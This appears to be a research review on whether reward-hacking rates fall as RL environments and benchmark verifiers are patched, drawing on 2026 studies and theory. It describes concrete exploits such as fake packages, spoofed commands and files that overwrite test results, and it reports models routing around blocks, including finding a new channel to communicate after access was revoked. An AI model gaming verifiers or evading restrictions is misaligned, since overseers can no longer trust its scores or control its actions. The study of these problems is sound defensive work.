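# Measuring whether exploit rates converge as reinforcement-learning environments are patched

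## Training environments, exploits and patches

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model on the results of its own attempts. The developer sets a task, the model tries it many times, a program scores each try, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of behaviour more frequent. The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and models often find ways to score well without doing the work. Developers then repair the task or the scoring program, and sooner or later a model finds another shortcut. It is an open question whether repeated repairs make shortcuts rarer, with their rate approaching zero or a stable low level, or whether models just replace each shortcut with another.

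### How an environment produces reward

An environment consists of a task, the workspace in which a model attempts it, and a verifier, the program that checks the result and assigns the reward. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open collection of 4,567 environments for models that work at a command line. Each contains written instructions, a recipe for building a container (a small isolated computer), a suite of tests, a script that solves the task, and a configuration file. The model reads the instructions and issues commands in the container, turn after turn. When it stops, the tests run. The reward is the fraction of tests that pass, plus 0.2 if all pass.

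Shen and colleagues train the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Attempts above the average become more probable and those below it less probable, while a clipping rule limits the size of each update. In an invented example, a task has eight tests and the model makes four attempts. Three are honest and pass two tests each, for a reward of 0.25. The fourth games the tests, passes all eight and receives a reward of 1.2. The average is about 0.49, so the fourth attempt is 0.71 above it and each honest attempt is 0.24 below. Because the update depends on the rewards and not on how the model passed the tests, it makes gaming the tests more likely and honest work less likely.

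Training can strengthen a shortcut only after at least one attempt has used it, because until then the shortcut has earned no reward to compare with that of other attempts. When only some attempts use it, their share can rise quickly. Once every attempt uses it and earns the same reward, none scores above the average, and training stops reinforcing it. A shortcut that a model almost never finds can therefore remain in an environment for a long time without appearing in the training data.

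Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 560 of their environments, and its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, rose from 3.1 to 10.7 per cent. Before adding an environment to the collection, they check that every test fails on an untouched workspace and passes with the reference solution. A further audit of the tasks that every attempt failed led them to discard 94 tasks, about 2 per cent, for design flaws such as tests that enforce a convention the instructions never mention. These checks catch tests that are broken or too strict, but they reveal very little about whether a model could pass the tests with a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

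### One task, three exploits

Task 1219 in the SETA collection shows what can happen in that space. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, use it as an example. A server that runs automated browser tests needs to take screenshots at three screen resolutions. The model has to install and configure a virtual display, so that a standard query command lists all three. Models found three independent ways to pass without doing so. One was to install packages that had the right names and nothing useful inside. Another was to start a dummy process that looked from outside like the display server. The last was to replace the query command with a substitute that printed the expected resolutions. (The paper's figure and its running text describe the three somewhat differently, but both treat them as independent.)

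Each of these is an exploit, meaning a way to get the reward without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is a model's use of an exploit, in training or in an evaluation, and the term implies nothing about motive. A patch is a change that aims to block exploits, and a revision is the resulting version of the environment. Zhong and colleagues instead use "exploit" for a single successful attempt, so a thousand successful attempts with the same trick count as a thousand exploits, which matters when comparing counts between papers.

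Suppose the maintainers of task 1219 add a test that the query command is the genuine program. That blocks one exploit but, as Zhong and colleagues point out, leaves the other two open. It is unclear how much better the new revision is. The number of known exploits falls from three to two, but models can still pass the task dishonestly, so a count of hackable tasks does not change. The rate at which models pass it dishonestly may drop a great deal or not at all, depending on whether attempts that relied on the fake command switch to the fake packages. The patch may also make the tests reject some honest solutions, in which case part of any fall in the pass rate is unrelated to exploits.

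Zhong and colleagues found these exploits by giving three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) the task description and prompting them to pass the verifier without solving the task. The models did not have the verifier's source code. This shows that the exploits exist, but not how often a model with ordinary instructions would use them. Task 1219 is one of many hackable tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the same line of work, lists 241 of the 1,376 tasks in a January 2026 snapshot of SETA (17.5 per cent) as hackable.

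### Why developers patch

Exploits make evaluation scores unreliable, but during training they also change the model, and the change may extend well beyond the task in question. The best-known evidence is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the study found that learning to reward hack drastically raised the rates of other misbehaviour, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

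Developers can also respond to this without patching. The Anthropic team had more success with what they call inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that a model that hacks is still following instructions. Rogero notes that the technique has known gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. Developers who use it still have reason to patch, because it leaves the exploit in place, and a model that collects its reward through the exploit gets no practice at the task.

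### The nearest unblocked strategy

The usual argument for why a model that loses one shortcut would find another is called "nearest unblocked strategy". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, set it out on Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose entries the discussion forum LessWrong now hosts. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI with the goal of making people happy. Its programmers notice that it plans to give people heroin, and they add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine. They penalise a list of drugs, and it starts designing a drug that isn't on the list. Several patches later, it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin. Each time the programmers forbid what they have seen, the best remaining plan closely resembles the forbidden one but falls just outside the wording.

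In symbols, the argument is that the AI in round *i* ranks plans by a criterion *U*ᵢ, and the best plan it can reach, *X*ᵢ, turns out to be bad. The programmers patch this by adding a penalty *P*ᵢ, which produces a new criterion *U*ᵢ₊₁. The best plan under *U*ᵢ₊₁ looks acceptable until the AI becomes more capable. The AI can then reach more plans, and the new best plan, *X*ᵢ₊₁, is a close neighbour of *X*ᵢ that escapes *P*ᵢ.

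The argument also does not require a hidden desire for the forbidden thing. An earlier version, called "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor" and available in the revision history on LessWrong, explains that when a block removes the highest-ranked solutions, the next one in the ranking takes their place and tends to be similar.

Arbital gives three conditions for this problem to arise. First, some process must be searching for whatever satisfies the criterion. Second, there must be too many options for anyone to list all the neighbours of a forbidden plan, which rules out noughts and crosses, where every square can be checked. Third, the people in charge must lack an exact test for what they value. Chess meets the second condition but not the third. A program can identify a won game exactly, so the definition of checkmate has never needed a patch.

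Training at a command line seems to meet all of these conditions, though the degree to which it meets the last one varies. In task 1219, the tests check some outward signs of a working display, and there are many ways to produce those signs without one. Where a verifier can check exactly what the developer wants, there may be little to patch except the infrastructure around the check. Patching is likely to work better in some kinds of environment than in others, and an average over all of them could hide the difference.

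The argument also leaves open the possibility that the next best route is the honest solution. For training purposes, a patch is good enough if the remaining exploits are harder to find than the task is to do honestly. This helps less on tasks that the model cannot do honestly, and Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that do not reward hack on standard tasks may resume doing so on harder variants.

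Developers who repair a verifier one exploit at a time are doing something close to building a system that maximises one thing and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, which one commenter on the Arbital entry thought reasonable people would not do. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post, describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, receives a rule against breaking white vases, and then breaks a blue one. One commenter replied that people who write patches know their systems well enough to write semi-general ones. That is a fair point, and it is a reason to examine how broad the patches in the data are. A test that the query command is genuine resembles the rule about white vases. A test that takes a screenshot at each resolution and inspects it would come closer to a rule about all vases, because it checks whether the display serves its purpose.

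Another commenter on the same post gives a real example of the pattern: Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame and several times found a nearby strategy after the rules changed. Rogero reports a more recent case, in which the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions that its models were using to cheat, and the models tried to get around the block with other commands. These cases show that displacement happens, but not at what rate or whether it continues indefinitely.

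### Two expectations

One view is that exploits come from a finite set of faults, which patching gradually removes. Some of these faults are in code that many environments share. Zhong and colleagues give the example of KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast code for graphics processors. All its tasks use the same evaluation code, so a single timing fault makes every task exploitable until one repair fixes them all. They also find similar exploit patterns across different benchmarks, and their automated patching loop relies on this similarity when it passes repairs from one task to the next. If most exploits are of this kind, patching should make quick and lasting progress.

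The stock of exploits may be larger than it looks, however. Bercovich and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the paper by Zhong and colleagues, stress that the exploits in their dataset are specific to each task rather than to the shared machinery, which makes them harder to patch. The two statements are compatible if there are few kinds of exploit but many tasks where they work. Replacing a system command is one kind of exploit, but every task whose tests rely on a command may need its own check. Developers also keep adding tasks. The first SETA release, in January 2026, had 400 tasks according to CAMEL-AI's *SETA* announcement, and by July the collection had grown more than tenfold. Some faults also cannot be patched in the verifier. Zhong and colleagues mention a task that asks for a file to be securely overwritten, where the container offers no way to tell afterwards whether the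 file was securely overwritten or simply deleted.

The rival view is that the stock of usable faults is not fixed, because a stronger model will always find routes that its predecessor missed. Arbital's *Patch resistance* warns that whatever developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. Zhong and colleagues, although interested in shared faults, write that new classes of exploit "surface with every model generation".

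Rogero adds a case from OpenAI in the summer of 2026, where models in training had exploited an internal software system for over two months. OpenAI revoked their access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days, the models had found a new way to use the same system to communicate. Rogero is not a neutral source, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. But the same survey calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models reward hack more often. It is firmer only on the claim that their methods become more sophisticated, which could happen even if they used exploits less.

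The two views predict the same data at first. If developers patch an environment against one model and then retest that model, its exploits should succeed less often, either because the faults are running out or because no stronger model has yet been tested to find more. Testing a stronger model on the patched environment can distinguish the two views. It should find little to exploit if the stock of faults is finite and mostly spent, but otherwise the success rate should jump back up. The truth could also be a mixture, in which faults in shared code run out while each generation of models still finds a few in individual tasks. In that case, the level at which the rate settles matters more than whether it falls.

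## What it would mean for exploit rates to converge

An exploit rate depends on who is attacking the environment and how hard they try. Let *r*(*k*, *g*, *b*) be the probability that an attacker of model generation *g*, working with search budget *b*, exploits revision *k* of an environment. Revision 0 is the environment as first released, and each patch raises *k* by one. The budget covers whatever limits the search, such as the number of attempts, the length of each attempt, and whether the attacker can read the verifier's source code. Whether patching converges depends on how *r* changes as *k* grows.

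The number of attempts each model gets can greatly change the measured exploit rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *b* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵇ. At *p* = 5 per cent, 50 attempts give a 92 per cent chance. An environment can therefore show few exploits when each model tries once and still reward an exploit during training, where one success is enough for reinforcement to begin.

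Exploit attempts succeed far more often on some tasks than on others. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) developed the automated patching loop of Zhong and colleagues further and ran it on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They then gave Claude Opus 5 the patched verifiers' source code and three attempts to exploit each task, and 63.1 per cent of the attempts succeeded. If all the tasks had been equally exploitable, about 95 per cent of them would have been exploited at least once. Only 71.6 per cent were, because the successes clustered on the same tasks. Such an average rate mixes tasks that are almost impossible to exploit with tasks that are still very easy to exploit.

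Whether the exploit rate falls depends as much on what the attacker knows as on how often it tries. The loop begins by moving the verifier into a separate sandbox that the model cannot modify. This step cut GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate per attempt from 43.5 to 19.9 per cent when it attacked without the source code. When it had the source code, the rate rose from 82.4 to 89.9 per cent.

### Zero, a floor or no settled limit

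With the attacker and its budget fixed, *r* could fall towards zero as the revisions accumulate, or to a floor above zero that further patches do not lower. It could also keep moving up and down without settling. This last outcome requires some patches to keep raising *r*, because a rate that no longer rises must settle somewhere at or above zero.

Patches can make matters worse if a maintainer replaces old checks instead of adding to them. A well-studied parallel comes from simulated evolution. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved predator and prey robots against each other and describe how such contests usually end in a cycle. One population adopts strategy A, which beats the opponents' strategy B. The opponents switch to C, which beats A, and the first population answers with D. But B beats D, so the opponents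 return to B, the first population returns to A, and the cycle repeats. Both sides keep improving against their current opponent without getting better overall.

Rerunning every known exploit after each patch checks that the old ones stay blocked, but an environment that blocks them all may be no harder to exploit in a new way. Evolutionary researchers do something similar when they test against a "hall of fame" of past opponents. Simione and Nolfi report that, in earlier experiments, robots that evolved against the full archive got better and better against its members but ended up less effective than robots that evolved without it.

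Early on, it is difficult to tell whether an exploit rate is falling to zero or to a floor above zero. Suppose one environment's rate goes 20, 10, 5 per cent and another's goes 20, 11, 6.5. The first rate halves each time and is heading for zero, while the second halves its distance from a floor of 2 per cent. By the third measurement, they differ by 1.5 points. Many published results have only two measurements. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), for example, hardening the environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, a large improvement that is compatible with any of the three outcomes.

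A developer can also patch until an attacker finds nothing. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a Xiaomi model, describes an agent that probed training environments for exploits. The developers patched the exploits it found and ran it again, and the new checks repeatedly exposed further weaknesses. They stopped when the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. This is a sensible stopping rule, but it shows only that *r* had become too small for one attacker with one budget to observe.

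### A theorem about unhackable rewards

It would be better still to prove that a revision has no exploits left for any attacker. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proof is possible. They compare a true reward, which captures what the developer wants, with a proxy reward, which is what training actually maximises. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and *J*(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards discounted. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

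*J*_proxy(π) > *J*_proxy(π′) while *J*_true(π) < *J*_true(π′).

Switching from π′ to π increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values all three rooms equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it is unhackable, because one clean room never scores higher than two.

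The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. One policy might clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.6 and the second 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher because of a small difference in attic cleaning, since it leaves out the much larger difference in kitchen cleaning.

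The main theorem generalises this. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. It also requires the set of policies under consideration to contain an open set, which means roughly that for some policy the set includes every slight variation of its probabilities. Under these conditions, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. (The theorem also sets aside true rewards that value every policy equally.)

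The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If the weight vectors for the true and proxy rewards point in different directions, then within any open set of policies some small change raises one total and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result by comparing the slopes of the two reward totals at each policy. The result still holds when only policies that are close to optimal or almost deterministic are considered, because both sets contain open sets.

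For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line.

This rules out a general guarantee for patching. Each patch replaces one proxy with another, and no revision is safe against every possible policy unless its verifier ranks all policies exactly as the developer would. The theorem may not cover a particular language model, because the model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are situations it could face, so the policies it can express need not contain an open set. But a guarantee that holds for any future model has to cover all policies.

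The theorem does not address how often exploits occur. An environment counts as hackable whether a model exploits it in half of its attempts or in one in a million, so patches could take the rate from one to the other and the environment would still count as hackable. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts disagreements that hardly matter, in which the proxy undervalues excellent behaviour that training would never discover. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the definition "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting each disagreement by the probability that training encounters it, which would bring the definition closer to *r*.

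### Rows and diagonals

If proof is unavailable, whether patching converges has to be measured, but the question is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the attacker. An evaluator could test the same attacker on each new revision of the environment, or test each revision against the newest model. The second is what happens in practice, because developers patch environments in order to train the next model in them.

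The grid below uses invented figures to show how much the answers can differ. Each patch halves the exploit rate, each model generation doubles it, and the budget stays the same.

| | Revision 0 | Revision 1 | Revision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | **20%** | 10% | 5% |
| Generation 2 | 40% | **20%** | 10% |
| Generation 3 | 80% | 40% | **20%** |

Along every row, the exploit rate halves with each patch. The diagonal, in bold, pairs each revision with the model current at the time, and there the rate stays at 20 per cent. Testing only generation 1 would therefore give the false impression that patching converges quickly. The patches do have an effect, since generation 3 would exploit the environment 80 per cent of the time without them, but someone who looked only at the diagonal might miss it.

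The grid follows the rule

*r* = *r*₀ · *a*ᵏ · *c*ᵍ,

where *a* is the factor by which one patch multiplies the rate, *c* is the factor for one model generation, and *r*₀ sets the overall level. In the example, *a* is 0.5, *c* is 2 and *r*₀ is 10 per cent. One step along a row multiplies the rate by *a*, so rows fall whenever *a* is below 1. One step along the diagonal multiplies it by *a* · *c*, so the diagonal falls only if *a* · *c* is below 1. If each generation raised the rate by half instead of doubling it, the diagonal would go 20, 15, 11.25. If each generation tripled it, the diagonal would go 20, 30, 45, even though every patch worked as well as before.

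A developer need not release exactly one patch per generation. With *m* patches per generation, the condition becomes *a*ᵐ · *c* < 1. In the example, two patches per generation would be enough to halve the diagonal at each step. A developer can always meet this condition by patching faster, provided that each additional patch is as good as the last.

That proviso is the weakest part of the rule. When Zeng and colleagues tested Opus 5 with source-code access at several points in their patching loop, its success rate fell by about 10 per cent per iteration over the first two iterations and by about 1 per cent per iteration over the last five. A constant *a* would have to lie between the early and late values, and it would predict a fall to zero that the data may not support. Allowing for a floor above zero requires an extra term in the formula, and if the floor is higher for stronger models,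 the diagonal can rise even after every row has settled.

The rule also assumes that a patch reduces every attacker's rate by the same factor. In the same experiment, with the source code available, complete hardening left GPT-5.6-Sol with 60 per cent of its original success rate, Opus 5 with 64 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 48 per cent. The rule also produces impossible values if *c* is above 1, since a fourth generation would exploit revision 0 of the invented environment 160 per cent of the time. Applying the rule to the odds, *r*/(1 − *r*), instead of the rate avoids this, but the factors for the three models still differ. In addition, *a* can exceed 1 for an individual step, as it did when the separate sandbox raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate. The rule is much less useful for forecasting than for showing what one needs to know.

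### Telling better patches from changed models

A developer's own records usually contain only the diagonal. Taking logarithms of the rule shows what is missing:

log *r* = log *r*₀ + *k* log *a* + *g* log *c*.

If *k* and *g* always rise together, the data determine the sum of log *a* and log *c* but not the two values separately. The flat record of 20, 20, 20 fits equally well whether patches halve the rate and generations double it, or neither has any effect. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and a longer record of the same kind would not solve it.

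A falling record is no clearer, since a sequence of 20, 10, 5 could mean either that the patches work and the models have stayed the same, or that the patches are useless and each new model is half as inclined to cheat as the last. When the hacking rate is measured on ordinary runs, *c* combines a model's skill at finding exploits with its willingness to use them, and developers work directly on that willingness. While the *MiMo-V2.6* team was cleaning its environments, it also trained the model on examples in which it reconsiders a faulty step and then does the task properly. If the model's hacking rate fell afterwards, either the cleaning or the training could be responsible.

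*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in early training and evaluation runs earned rewards by copying reference solutions left in the environment. The developers then removed the leaked material and protected the test files. Comparing the early runs with a later, more fully trained model would therefore involve a change in both the environment and the model.

Evolutionary biologists face this problem when they study hosts and parasites. A parasite may infect its hosts at a constant rate because neither is changing, or because each adaptation on one side cancels an adaptation on the other. Simione and Nolfi call the second possibility the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. Biologists distinguish the two cases with time-shift experiments, in which they freeze samples and test organisms from one date against opponents from another.

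Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, did this with bacteria that live inside leaves and the viruses (phages) that infect them. They sampled eight trees in each of four months and tested 768 bacterial isolates from September against 32 phage populations, one for each tree and month. The bacteria resisted phages from earlier months better than phages from September. This could have been because phages were scarcer earlier in the year, so the researchers also tested July phages on bacteria from July and September. The September bacteria were more resistant, and because the phages were the same in both tests, the bacteria must have changed.

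For environments, the equivalent is to run old models on new revisions, which fills in the rows and measures the patches, and new models on old revisions, which fills in the columns and measures the change in models. If the simple rule held exactly, one cell off the diagonal would be enough. Generation 1's exploit rate falls from 20 per cent on revision 0 to 10 per cent on revision 1, so *a* = 0.5, and the flat diagonal then gives *c* = 2. Since patches affect different models differently, a real study needs many more cells. The review *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* recommends tests against past, contemporary and future opponents, and explains that a response on both sides indicates escalation. Simione and Nolfi use the same complete design, which their field calls a master tournament.

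The pattern along a row or column can also distinguish steady progress from a cycle. If a new revision resists every earlier model, the patches are generally effective. If it resists last year's model but an older one can exploit it, the maintainers may have dropped an earlier protection. Koskella and Parr draw a similar distinction between an arms race and fluctuating selection, in which adaptations work against recent opponents but lose their effect against more distant ones.

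The design works only if someone has kept the old models and revisions. Where some are missing, overlaps can help. Researchers can compare two models directly only if both have results on the same benchmark, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by using shared models to place many benchmarks on one scale. Developers could link exploit data in a similar way by running each new model on the previous revision as well as the current one. This would still assume that one scale fits all models, though, and the unequal effects in the data from Zeng and colleagues count against that. If the old exploits are public, the training data of new models may also describe them, which would complicate the results on old revisions.

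### A diagonal with a moving model

The model and the environment can also change together within a single training run. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes 72 simulated systems of rules in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. A model proposes strategies, and its reward depends on how a simulator scores their outcomes. After each iteration, every successful loophole strategy leads to a written rule against it. The rule is added to the model's next prompt, and strategies that break it receive no reward.

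Of these environments, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before legislators, regulators or courts closed known loopholes. For 61 per cent of the historical fixes, the trained model found a strategy that the fix would have blocked. A frozen copy of the model, which received a growing list of patches but no training, did so for 43 per cent. The comparison is not fully controlled, but it suggests that testing patches against a fixed model can make them look more effective than they are against a model that continues to learn.

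Liu and colleagues conclude that the process "does not converge to stability". This fairly describes their runs, but a language model wrote the patches as sentences, and many of them prohibited the visible wording of a strategy without removing the mechanism that earned it reward. The results are therefore evidence about the kind of narrow patch that Arbital's argument describes. A verifier that checks the result in a different way might behave differently. Liu and colleagues also base their conclusion largely on a growing count of loopholes, which is not the same as a stable or rising exploit rate.

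### Frequency, number and severity

The probability *r* measures the frequency of exploits. One could also count the distinct exploits that still work, or measure how much damage each use does. If each run uses at most one exploit, and exploit *i* has severity *s*ᵢ and occurs in a share *f*ᵢ of runs, then frequency is the sum of the *f*ᵢ, the number of exploits in use is the number of *f*ᵢ above zero, and expected damage per run is the sum of the products *f*ᵢ · *s*ᵢ.

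The number of exploits and the exploit rate can both fall while the expected damage per run rises. In a hypothetical case, a model uses a mild exploit of severity 1 in 18 per cent of runs and a serious one of severity 10 in 2 per cent. The exploit rate is 20 per cent and the expected damage per run is 0.38. A patch then blocks the mild exploit. In most of the affected runs the model goes back to doing the task honestly, but in some it switches to the serious exploit, which now occurs in 5 per cent of all runs. The number of exploits has fallen from two to one and the exploit rate from 20 to 5 per cent, but the expected damage per run has risen to 0.50.

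The number of exploits found can also rise while exploits become less frequent. Zeng and colleagues describe one software-repair task on which a new attack followed each patch. The attacker first replaced the tests, then tampered with the functions that compared results, and later tried to skip tests or fabricate their answers. But when Opus 5 attacked the final version with access to the source code, it failed in all three attempts, whereas it succeeded in all three against a version patched only once. Three attempts per version on one task prove little about the general rate, but they show why a growing list of exploits need not mean that patching is failing.

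Liu and colleagues did longer runs of 100 iterations in five environments. The best scores levelled off early, while the number of loopholes kept growing. Many of the later strategies scored poorly and reused an earlier mechanism in language that looked more compliant. Counting mechanisms instead of strategies would have shown slower growth, so the count depends heavily on what qualifies as new.

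Even the immediate payoff of an exploit varies. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known exploits in games and compares a model's win rate when it uses them with its win rate when it does not. Reading a planted solution file reliably raised the win rate. Logical bugs raised it in some games, but in others models triggered the bug without turning it into a win. Patching a bug that models trigger without benefit makes hacking less frequent but barely changes the model's reward.

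Severity is the hardest of these quantities to measure because it requires judgment. Liu and colleagues had a language model rate each strategy's severity from 1 to 4. On the historical regulations, an evolutionary search over prompts produced the most severe strategies, averaging 2.9 compared with 1.9 for reinforcement learning. Its strategies were also the least feasible, averaging 1.9 compared with 2.8 for reinforcement learning, and the researchers attribute their high severity scores to invented institutional details. Evaluators therefore need to check that exploits work before using severity scores to tell whether patches are removing the worst ones.

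## Success rate of a fixed attacker after each patch

Measuring a fixed attacker's success on every revision fills in one row of the grid. Four studies from 2026 do this or something close to it, and in them patching ranges from complete success to very modest progress. The differences seem to come largely from how well the original environment separated the model from the verifier, how much the attacker knew, and who decided when to stop searching for exploits. In this section, the exploit rate is the attack success rate, per attempt unless stated otherwise.

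### How the measurement works

The first step is to run a loop that produces the revisions. One model attacks the environment. If it earns the reward, a judge checks that it used an exploit, because models told to cheat sometimes do the task instead. On Terminal-Bench, Zhong and colleagues found that 10 per cent of the rewarded attacks were honest solutions. Another model reads the record of the attack and patches the verifier. A solver then attempts the task honestly in the patched environment, and if it fails, the patching model tries again. The next attack targets the new revision. The loop ends when the attacker finds no exploit within its budget or when the iterations run out.

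The researchers save copies of the environment as they patch it and test each copy with a held-out attacker. The success rate of the attacker used in the patching loop is a poor measure of how exploitable the patched environment is, because the patches target exactly the exploits that attacker found.

The studies differ in what they run against each revision. Zhong and colleagues collected one set of attacks on KernelBench and scored the same submissions against every revision, so that only the verifier changed. They argue that this is as good as running new attacks, because their held-out attackers never see the verifier or learn whether an attack passed, and so would submit the same attacks each time. A model in training differs because its rewards gradually reveal what the verifier accepts. Zeng and colleagues ran new attacks on every revision, which lets the attacker adapt to changes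 it can see but adds some random variation.

The attack success rate should be reported with the legitimate solve rate, because a useless verifier that rejects every submission also has an attack success rate of zero. Zeng and colleagues therefore put each patch through three checks. A reviewing model rejects patches that change what counts as completing the task, a replay confirms that recorded honest solutions still pass, and a new solver attempts the task without seeing the verifier or the reference solution. On one image-classifier task, all 11 recorded solutions still passed after a patch, but the new solver's honest attempt failed because its program relied on a file that the patched environment no longer passed to the verifier. The patching model then restored the file while keeping the new protections.

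When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without these checks, Claude Opus 5's legitimate solve rate on the final revision was 71.2 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent when the checks were included. Its success rate as a verifier-aware attacker was also lower, at 57.5 per cent compared with 63.1 per cent. The version without the checks would therefore look better on attack success rate alone, even though it rejected far more honest work.

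### Isolation and the first patch

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test of a single patch. Their system, BenchJack, guides a coding agent through a benchmark's evaluation code, lists the weaknesses and builds an exploit meant to work on as many tasks as possible. They applied it to ten benchmarks in areas including software engineering, web navigation and desktop computing. On nine of them, the exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving any task. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, one short file that the test framework loads automatically overwrote every test result.

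A second coding agent then patched each benchmark, after which the original exploits succeeded on almost no tasks. But when BenchJack searched the patched benchmarks again, its success rate per task fell to less than half the original on only four of the ten. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among those that remained highly exploitable. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts this displacement, and replaying the old exploits would not have detected it.

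Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original design. If the model and the verifier share a container or even a process, the model can tamper with the checking, including any check that a patch adds. They say developers have to undo such design choices, since patching the code cannot move the boundary between the model and the verifier. The benchmarks that held up better had stronger isolation, deterministic scoring and structured parsing of the model's output.

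This explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results, and their own classification fits it only loosely. SWE-bench Pro, one of the four that responded well, has the same two major flaws as FrontierSWE, which is not among the four. Those flaws are poor isolation and trust in output that the model can influence. AgentBench and NetArena also share a major flaw, which is that the evaluator runs or parses data under the model's control, but only AgentBench responded well.

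Zeng and colleagues provide a better test of isolation, because they ran their loop on the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with and without a separate sandbox for the verifier. After 15 iterations, when Opus 5 was given no information about the verifier or known exploits, its attacks succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time with the sandbox and 33.3 per cent without it. When it was given descriptions of published exploits, the rates were 5.2 per cent with the sandbox and 82.0 per cent without it. Isolation evidently blocks whole classes of known exploits that patches inside a shared workspace mostly fail to stop.

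In the shared workspace, patching slowly lowered the unhinted success rate from 69.9 per cent before any patch to 48.7 after five iterations, 38.9 after ten and 33.3 after fifteen. The rate was still falling when the experiment ended, so a poorly isolated environment may just need many more patches. One failed patch, as in most of the BenchJack results, is therefore not enough evidence that further patches would achieve nothing.

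Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of patching and renewed attack on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The exploit rate fell in every round and ended below 10 per cent on all four, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These were the benchmarks on which the first patch had already worked, so the results show how far patching can lower the rate under favourable conditions. The results for ten unselected benchmarks would almost certainly have been worse.

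Those zeros should be read cautiously for two other reasons. BenchJack both supplied the exploits that guided the patches and measured the outcome, so the patches were not tested against a held-out attacker. Wang and colleagues' main results also give only hack rates for the patched benchmarks, not legitimate solve rates, so they don't show how many legitimate solutions the patched versions reject.

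A low rate may also be less stable than it looks. Most of the 219 flaws that BenchJack identified affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark. If one undiscovered flaw that affects every task remains, the success rate could jump from zero to nearly 100 per cent.

### An attack success rate of zero on KernelBench

The clearest case in which held-out attackers stopped succeeding is the hacker-fixer loop that Zhong and colleagues ran on KernelBench. Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, attacked and patched the 100 tasks in KernelBench's easiest level for about 24 hours. It could read the verifier's source code for most of the run, and a shared store of patches passed repairs from one task to another. The held-out attackers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, were stronger models but could not read the source code.

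Because all these tasks use the same verifier, Zhong and colleagues measured results on only one, multiplying two square matrices. The reward is the reported speed-up over a reference program, and an attack counted as a success if the verifier reported a speed-up of at least 12 times. For the hinted attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro received descriptions of 15 published exploits and made 133 attempts, about nine per exploit. It also made 49 unhinted attacks and 49 honest attempts. The table shows the share of each that the verifier accepted.

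| Revision | Hinted attacks | Unhinted attacks | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Iteration 2 | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Iteration 5 | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Iteration 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
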